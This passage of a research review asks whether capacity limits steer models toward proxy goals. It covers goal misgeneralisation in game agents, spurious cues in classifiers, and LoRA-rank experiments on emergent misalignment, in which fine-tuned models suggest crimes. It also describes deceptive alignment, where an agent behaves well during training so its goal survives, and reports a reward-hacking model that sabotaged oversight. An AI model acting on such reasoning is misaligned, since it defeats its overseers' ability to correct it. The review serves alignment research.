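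The model can refer to stand-in goals in just as few bits. It probably also has the concept "what the user will approve of", which differs from what the user wants whenever the user is mistaken. If each goal takes 20 bits to specify, a preference for short goals favours neither, and which one the model learns depends on whether training includes cases where they differ.

This counterargument applies mainly to large models. A small model may have no room for the concept, so it would have to build the goal from simpler parts or use an approximation. A capacity limit then makes the intended goal harder to represent relative to a crude stand-in. The order of training also matters. A game-playing agent that starts from random parameters has no concepts for its goal to refer to when that goal begins to form, whereas a language model learns many of its concepts in pretraining, before developers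 train it to follow instructions.

A model can also know the intended goal without pursuing it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a model that adopts the training objective as its own goal from one that learns the objective only as a fact about the world. In the second case, they describe a possible failure called deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well so that training won't change it.

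In their toy example, an agent does the same task five times, and only the first two attempts are training. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If the agent goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the other three attempts. To act this way, the agent must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, understand something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of being changed to end.

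Such an agent would undermine the comparison in bits because it needs no stored exceptions. It can work out the rewarded action in each case from what it knows about training, so more corrections would add nothing to the length of the stand-in solution. Hubinger and colleagues present deceptive alignment as hypothetical and find it unclear how a model's capacity would affect it.

### Agents that follow the wrong goal in games

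Langosco and colleagues tested which goal game-playing agents pursue when two goals fit the training. They used CoinRun, two mazes, and a game with keys and chests.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
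| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the second maze, colour and shape identified the reward equally well in training, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from the network and the training method. In the third game, collecting keys was a good strategy while keys were scarce. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because it had more chances to collect a key than to earn the reward.

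How often an agent gets the coin can overstate how well it has learned to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent had passed a coin, it ignored it and kept jumping at the end of the level. An agent trained with a method called ACE went back for the coin in the same situation, and got the coin in 65.42% of levels.

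The comparison in bits helps explain why randomising the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun's training levels had such a large effect. Langosco and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is 2,000 levels. Picking out one level takes about 16.6 bits, so listing 2,000 exceptions would take about 33,000 bits, even without storing a route to each coin. The rule "go to the coin" very probably takes fewer bits. Shah and colleagues corrected the goal another way, by placing coins at random in the last fifth of each training level. The agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

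The cheese maze fits the comparison less well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Counting exceptions gives every mistake equal weight, but an agent that heads for the corner when the cheese is a few squares away loses little reward, so training only weakly discourages the stand-in goal.

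The comparison also assumes that an agent has one goal stored in one place. Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the final wall, whether or not a coin was present, with no significant difference between the two cases. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor moved through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned the intended goal.

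None of this tests a capacity limit. Langosco and colleagues used the same type of network throughout and varied the training levels, not the network's size. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods by scoring agents on both the proxy and the true goal in levels where the two differ, and checks that the agents remain competent in levels where the two agree. Scoring networks of different sizes in the same way would show whether smaller agents are more likely to learn the proxy.

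### Birds, backgrounds and blond men

Experiments on image classifiers have varied model size directly. A classifier has no goal in the sense that an agent does, but it can rely on the wrong cue, so the same question arises about which of two solutions training produces. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, most of them against a matching background of water or land. It also used pictures of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people were men. A network can classify most of the pictures correctly by relying on the background or the person's sex, but it will then fail on landbirds over water or on blond men.

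The researchers measured the error for each combination of label and misleading cue and reported the highest error. Some combinations were rare, so the researchers gave those extra weight in training to make every combination count equally. They also made an artificial dataset with the same structure.

| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 25.6% | Over 60% |
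| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | About 55% |

The larger models had a lower average error but did much worse on new pictures from the rare groups. They got every training picture right, so they must have fitted the rare ones in a way that did not generalise. The small models couldn't fit every training picture. The smallest celebrity classifier had an error of 12.4% on its worst training group, but what it learned worked fairly well on new pictures from that group. These results are real examples of a capacity limit pushing a model towards the intended solution.

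Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A rough count on their artificial dataset can check this. It has 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy numbers that indicate the right label and 100 much cleaner numbers that indicate the misleading attribute. Even the best rule based on the first set gets about 16% of labels wrong, which leaves about 480 examples to memorise. A rule based on the second set identifies the attribute almost perfectly, but the attribute disagrees with the label in 10% of examples, so the misleading rule leaves fewer to memorise, at 300.

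If the groups are the same size, the attribute disagrees with the label half the time and the misleading rule has 1,500 exceptions, far more than 480. In that case, Sagawa and colleagues found that large models did better on the worst group than any small model. They also proved a version of the result for a simpler, linear model. Their proof measures each exception by the size of the weights needed to memorise it, not in bits.

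An unusual remedy followed from this explanation: discarding most of the common examples until all groups were the same size. This left only 3.4% of the celebrity pictures. A large model trained on those had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small model trained on all the pictures, and its average error was about the same. Balancing the data therefore helped the rare groups more than limiting capacity did.

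The limit also helped only because rare groups were given extra weight. Without that weight, Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers of every size did badly on those groups. When rare groups carry little weight, a small model can keep relying on the misleading cue because the resulting mistakes hardly affect the training loss.

### Larger models that do better

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training without extra weights, using several kinds of image network and the text model BERT. Larger models did not perform worse on the worst group in any setting, and they sometimes performed better. On the bird pictures, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows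 from another. Size made no significant difference on the celebrity pictures. Networks that started from random parameters did not improve with size.

The benefit of pretraining fits Sagawa and colleagues' explanation. If a larger pretrained network already has good features for telling birds apart, the intended rule makes fewer mistakes and leaves fewer examples to memorise. The benefit also fits the argument about pointing to an existing concept, though Pham and colleagues did not test why pretraining helped. *Change is Hard* (2023) reports consistent gains for the worst-performing group from larger and more varied pretraining datasets. Results were mixed across types of image network, and on text tasks the basic version of BERT was competitive with the alternatives.

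More recent work suggests that size alone does not remove the problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models, which score other models' outputs and so help determine what those models learn. These reward models assess answers about pictures, but they can take a shortcut by relying on only one kind of input, such as the text. Among models with two, four and eight billion parameters, the largest was the most accurate overall, but all three did poorly in some tests on data from a different source. Training designed to counter the shortcut raised average accuracy on such data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points, respectively, so it helped the largest model most. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly describes confident errors in language models that come from misleading associations in the training text and persist as models grow.

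### Compressed models

Experiments that vary an agent's size and measure which goal it pursues seem to be very rare. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to the question by compressing trained models and measuring which cues they follow.

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, stored the numbers in ten image-and-text models, such as CLIP, with fewer bits each. They compared the models' accuracy on ordinary pictures with their accuracy on counter-intuitive ones, where a familiar cue points to the wrong answer:

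gap = (accuracy on ordinary pictures − accuracy on counter-intuitive pictures) / accuracy on ordinary pictures.

A model that gets 80% of ordinary pictures and 60% of counter-intuitive ones right has a gap of 25%, because its accuracy falls by a quarter. Compression made the models rely more on misleading cues, although it could also improve their accuracy and make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The researchers attribute this to lower precision, which damages fine detail and leaves the model with coarser features. This made some models less sensitive to noise, but a misleading background is often a coarse feature too.

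An average score can hide such changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), a study of removing weights from language models, cites earlier work on reduced precision by Dutta and colleagues. In that work, between 5% and 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, even when overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

Other methods save computation by discarding parts of a picture as the model processes it. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) evaluates how this affects the worst group across many datasets and methods. In the bird pictures, patches of background matched the text more closely than patches showing the bird, while in the celebrity pictures the opposite was true. A method that keeps the best-matching patches would therefore tend to keep the misleading background in the bird pictures.

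Compressing a finished model damages a solution it has already learned, whereas a limit during training affects which solution it learns. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that taking larger steps in training produces networks that rely less on misleading cues and keep more of their accuracy when researchers remove some of their neurons. These networks learned compact solutions that relied on the intended cue, but this was because of the learning rate and not a limit on capacity.

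## Fine-tuning language models with few adjustable parameters

Changing every parameter of a large language model is expensive, so developers often fine-tune one by leaving its original parameters alone and training a small addition to them. The size of that addition is a capacity limit that researchers can set exactly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, varied this size and measured how broadly the model misbehaved afterwards, so their experiment bears on all three links of the claim.

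### Emergent misalignment

The experiment builds on work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to a set of 48, so rates from different sets of questions are not comparable.

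The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Training on other kinds of data can also produce the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

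### How LoRA limits an update

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning may change every number in them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that keeps a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. Training adjusts only B and A, which together contain r × (d + k) numbers.

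At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If the column is (1, 2, 0) and the row is (3, 0, 1), the update to a three-by-three matrix is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a multiple of (3, 0, 1). Such an update can only measure how far an input points in one direction and add a proportional amount of one fixed pattern to the output. A rank-64 update can do this for 64 pairs of directions and patterns.

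Drake and Eberstadt used Qwen2.5-32B, which represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 5,120 numbers. The table shows how much LoRA can adjust in a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix.

| Update | Adjustable numbers | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10,240 | 0.04% |
| Rank 8 | 81,920 | 0.3% |
| Rank 32 | 327,680 | 1.25% |
| Rank 64 | 655,360 | 2.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26,214,400 | 100% |

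Even a rank-1 update may provide plenty of storage. The model has 32 billion parameters, so a rank-1 update to all its matrices has roughly ten million adjustable numbers. At the storage rates that Song and Ye and Morris and colleagues measured, it could store 8 to 36 million bits, or about 1,300 to 6,000 bits for each of 6,000 examples. Those rates come from small networks trained from scratch and may not apply to LoRA. But the model can already write code, so it needs to store only what it could not have predicted. Low rank probably limits the kinds of change that training can make more than it limits storage.

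A low rank doesn't always hurt performance. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to the tasks they tried.

### Misbehaviour at different ranks

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples and asked it each of the eight selected questions 100 times. Another language model graded the 800 answers for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. An answer counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The grader's misalignment ratings matched GPT-4o's for 97.8% of 678 answers, and matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

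| Rank | Broadly misaligned, all answers | Broadly misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

Full fine-tuning on the same examples produced about 0.3% broadly misaligned answers. The training data taught the models to write insecure code, and the rate at which they did so rose unevenly with rank, reaching about 10% under full fine-tuning. So the model trained under the tightest limit learned its narrow task poorly and misbehaved most outside it.

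A model fine-tuned on code often answers ordinary questions with code, which leaves it fewer chances to express anything harmful. Writing more code at higher ranks would therefore lower the misalignment rate, but it cannot explain the whole fall, because the rate also fell by a factor of five among coherent prose answers (see the prose column). Drake and Eberstadt also tested a related model after full fine-tuning. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the share of prose answers from about a quarter to about 90%, and misalignment stayed below 2%.

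The difference between ranks 1 and 64 is also too large to be explained by which answers were sampled, since 10.4% of 800 is about 83 answers and 1.3% is about ten. However, the table has only one training run per rank, and results vary between runs. Rank 32 gave 5.1% in this run but averaged 3.4% over several, and one further run produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones. The order of neighbouring ranks is therefore uncertain.

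The contrast between rank 32 and full fine-tuning has better support, because Drake and Eberstadt replicated it in four more sets of runs. It also appeared in a version of the model without instruction training, at 1.8% for rank 32 and 0.06% for full fine-tuning. Training with LoRA on secure answers to the same requests left misalignment near zero. Full fine-tuning still did not produce broad misalignment when they changed the learning rate and the length of training.

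### Amplifying something the model already has

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern by what a small update can and cannot do:

1. The model already has an internal direction that represents a misaligned character, or persona.
2. Amplifying that direction makes insecure code somewhat more likely, which lowers the training loss.
3. An update of low rank has too few independent directions for training to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training amplifies the persona.
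4. The persona affects answers on every subject, so the misbehaviour spreads.
5. At a higher rank, training can build the separate mechanism, and amplifying the persona no longer helps.

On this account, fine-tuning needs to adjust only a few numbers to strengthen the persona, however much information the persona took to form, because the model has already learned it. Similarly, a goal takes little extra information to specify when it can refer to a concept the model has already learned.

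There is good evidence for the first step. Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's internal activity. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in models that fine-tuning had misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. The models probably learned such characters from fiction and other writing about them.

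To see whether low-rank training amplifies the persona, Drake and Eberstadt averaged the model's internal activity over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference as the persona direction. They then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's average activity on a fixed set of inputs, and calculated the cosine between this shift and the persona direction. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

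| Update | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | +0.17 |
| Rank 32 | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 |

These cosines are small, but two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.014, positive or negative. After LoRA fine-tuning on secure code, the cosine was close to zero.

The weight changes are consistent with this. Drake and Eberstadt calculated how much of each update lay along the persona direction. The amount was 3.7 times that along a random direction for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 times for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on either kind of code.

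The evidence for the second step is weaker. Before fine-tuning, pushing the model's activations along the persona direction lowered its loss on insecure code (slope −0.52), but also on secure code (slope −0.37). A misaligned character has no special reason to write secure code, so much of the benefit seems to come from something else that the direction represents. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was almost exactly zero, as the fifth step predicts.

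Full fine-tuning seems to have built the narrow skill without using the persona at any stage, rather than amplifying it early and suppressing it later. Drake and Eberstadt checked the model at eight points during training and never found more than 0.75% broad misalignment, although it began writing insecure code early. They also cut the finished update down to its largest components, and its cosine with the persona direction was negative however few they kept.

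Finally, they tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Adding it to the activity of a different model, which shared only pretraining with the first, raised misalignment to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model misaligned by bad medical advice, removing that model's own persona direction cut the rate from 21% to 10%, while removing random directions made no difference. The direction clearly contributes to the misbehaviour, but it doesn't explain the roughly half that remained in the second test.

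### A small update to a large model

This experiment limits only the capacity of the update. The model itself has 32 billion parameters and has learned from an enormous amount of text. Low-rank training produced broad misbehaviour by drawing on what the model already contained. A small network that starts from random parameters has no learned persona to amplify, so the result doesn't show how a capacity limit would affect it.

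The pattern disappeared when Drake and Eberstadt repeated the test on smaller models from the same family, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. If scarce capacity in general led to broad misalignment, these models should have shown at least as much of it as the large one.

The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, also had a persona. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 24% of its answers were misaligned, and the researchers could extract a persona direction from them. But moving along that direction did not lower the model's loss on insecure code, so training on that code did not favour it. In these experiments, a tight limit on the update led to broad misbehaviour only when the model was large enough for the persona to be a useful shortcut.

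### What rank leaves unexplained

Full fine-tuning doesn't always keep what a model learns narrow. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the large model on several harmful datasets and had the training answers rated separately for how openly harmful they were.

| Training data | Openly harmful (0 to 100) | Broadly misaligned after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% |
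| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66 | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on good medical advice led to only about 1% misalignment, so the subject of medicine isn't the cause. Open harmfulness doesn't explain how the three kinds of harmful advice rank either, since the most openly harmful kind produced the least misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that a second variable, representational distance, also matters. They argue that bad medical advice is already close to general misbehaviour in the model's representations, so learning it has broad effects however tightly training is constrained. Insecure code is further away, and learning it has broad effects only when a low rank prevents the model from learning it separately. This would reconcile the results, but their direct measure of distance barely distinguished code from medicine. They also did not test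 their theory's prediction that training on the medical data with LoRA would cause broad misalignment too.

They also measured how strongly the loss still depended on the persona direction after full fine-tuning, and this less direct measure matched the misalignment rates better. The dependence was weakest for code, then sports, finance and medicine, the same order as the misalignment rates. However, with only four datasets, the orders would match by chance one time in 24, and the rate for each of the three kinds of advice comes from a single training run.

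The change in the cosine's sign is also hard to explain by rank alone. As LoRA's rank increased, the shift towards the persona shrank but stayed positive, whereas full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved it away, by nearly the same amount on average over four runs. Full fine-tuning therefore differs from LoRA in some way besides the number of directions it allows. The two methods also used different learning rates.

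In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt limited the size of the update but not its rank, by fine-tuning all the parameters with a penalty that kept them close to their original values. Broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or less however strong the penalty was. But the stronger penalties also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, so those runs didn't test what happens when a small full-rank update still teaches the task.

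### Results with other models and datasets

According to Drake and Eberstadt, Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout their GPT-4o experiments, and insecure code caused broad misalignment. The same method and kind of data left Qwen2.5-32B almost unaffected. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general misbehaviour in GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that model to check. In Drake and Eberstadt's own tests on Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, fine-tuning raised the rate of insecure code from about 10% to 21%, while broad misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

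In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues confirmed that a very small update can misalign a model. They produced broad misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-1 updates in only nine layers. Six of the updates contributed to general misalignment, while two contributed mainly to misalignment on the subject of the training data. They also extracted a misalignment direction from one model and used it to remove misbehaviour from other models trained with higher-rank updates and on different data. Higher ranks had therefore not prevented misalignment in those models.

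Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, likewise found broad misalignment at both rank 1 and rank 32 when they trained the same model on risky financial advice. Their main result is a warning that differences in answer length can distort such experiments. Training on 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign the model and keep it aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model a second time.

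The comparison with harmless versions of the data also gives different results in different models. Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code, and between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the same code with an educational explanation raised this to between 4.5% and 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. At this size, insecure code may have too weak an effect to study reliably.

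Nadaf did find strong evidence for a persona in the same model. For each of four subjects, he identified four internal directions by having the model read the same answers, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The directions for the different subjects overlapped heavily. Blocking such directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it as high as 45.4%. However, blocking them also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so training did not switch to a narrower solution.

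### One persona or many nearby lessons

Some researchers explain the same results without a persona. Drake and Eberstadt cite Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who found that the proximity of features inside a model predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on 822 questions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each question was from its average activity on the training data. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always falls as distance increases. This average may somewhat overstate the relationship, because for each model they reported the layer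 with the strongest correlation.

They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a programming exercise whose code returned that advice. Moving data from a conversational format to code reduced broad misalignment by about half on average. This could help explain why insecure code causes less broad misalignment than bad advice does, since questions in ordinary language are closer to advice than to code.

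Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona. When they instructed a model to act as an evil persona instead of fine-tuning it, its misbehaviour showed no trend with distance. In one case, they took a misalignment direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, and the second model's misalignment increased.

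Drake and Eberstadt's measurements partly support this conclusion. After they corrected for directions in which the model's activity varies a lot anyway, the personas from code and medicine had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, and every other pair scored 0.12 or less. Their persona is therefore a group of loosely related directions rather than a single character. In both accounts, fine-tuning strengthens something the model has already learned, and what the model learned earlier affects how far a narrow lesson generalises.

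Drake and Eberstadt also pushed the 7-billion-parameter model's activity away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice. Once they stopped pushing, about 50% of its answers were misaligned instead of 24%. Pushing in random directions didn't have this effect. They think training had compensated for the push by strengthening the persona further.

### Explaining the bad behaviour in the prompt

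A small change to the training prompt can prevent much of the misbehaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to each training example telling the model to show the unwanted behaviour, then left it out when they tested the model. In a simple case, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. Models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when tested.

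The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model gives a flawed answer 1% of the time without the instruction and 50% of the time with it. The loss on that answer is then about 6.6 bits without the instruction and one bit with it, so changing how the model behaves in general would reduce the loss much less when the instruction is present. The meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues found that describing the model as malicious, or as a writer of subtly faulty code, reduced emergent misalignment, whereas a similar instruction that didn't mention the fault had no such effect.

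Drake and Eberstadt used a version that presented insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had asked for. At rank 32, broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 0%, and the shift towards the persona fell almost to zero. The model also learned less of the narrow behaviour. The share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%, but the share of that code with security flaws fell from 28% to 10%. These figures come from one training run for each version.

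The rank was the same with and without the instruction, so a tight limit on the update doesn't lead to broad misbehaviour by itself, even in the model where the effect of rank was clearest. Broad misbehaviour also requires training data that the model can fit better by amplifying the persona, and a few words of context can remove that advantage.

Inoculation doesn't erase the behaviour. Tan and colleagues still brought out broad misalignment with other instructions, including one that only described the kind of code the model writes. The model may have learned to misbehave only under certain conditions, which its developers might not think to test.

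### Does broad misbehaviour amount to a goal?

A model that suggests a bank robbery gives a harmful answer, but it may not be pursuing a goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires competent pursuit of a goal, which the eight questions test poorly because each calls for a single answer rather than a series of actions that lead to some result.

The answers also don't point to a common aim. Drake and Eberstadt describe content ranging from misogyny to an intention to destroy humanity. Even at rank 1, only about one answer in ten was misaligned, and a fifth of the answers were incoherent. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level much more consistently. If the misbehaviour also depends on how similar a question is to the training data, as Li and colleagues found, it looks more like a habit that spreads to similar situations than a goal the model pursues in new ones.

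The persona account makes it somewhat more plausible that a fine-tuned model has a goal. A villain in a story has aims and plans, and a model that imitates one could act on them given the opportunity. Wang and colleagues found that after training that rewarded wrong answers, some reasoning models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". In a separate test, a model trained on real programming tasks where it had cheated to earn reward showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Sabotaging oversight is closer to purposeful behaviour than expressing an offensive opinion is. But this training rewarded cheating directly, and the researchers didn't vary the size of the update, so the result doesn't show that a capacity limit creates goals.

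It is also unclear which ability the limit made more general. The rank-1 model gained no skill comparable to ridge regression, which let transformers handle new tasks. Instead, a tendency spread, and good tendencies can spread too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on safe responses about harassment and illegal activity. It became safer in other categories, including ones they had removed from the training data.

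To test whether the models from the rank experiment have goals, researchers would need to give them multi-step tasks in which different aims call for different actions. If the rank-1 model kept working towards the same harmful result when researchers changed the setting and blocked its first plan, the case that it has a goal would be much stronger. Running the same tasks at each rank would then show whether a tighter limit makes such behaviour more common.
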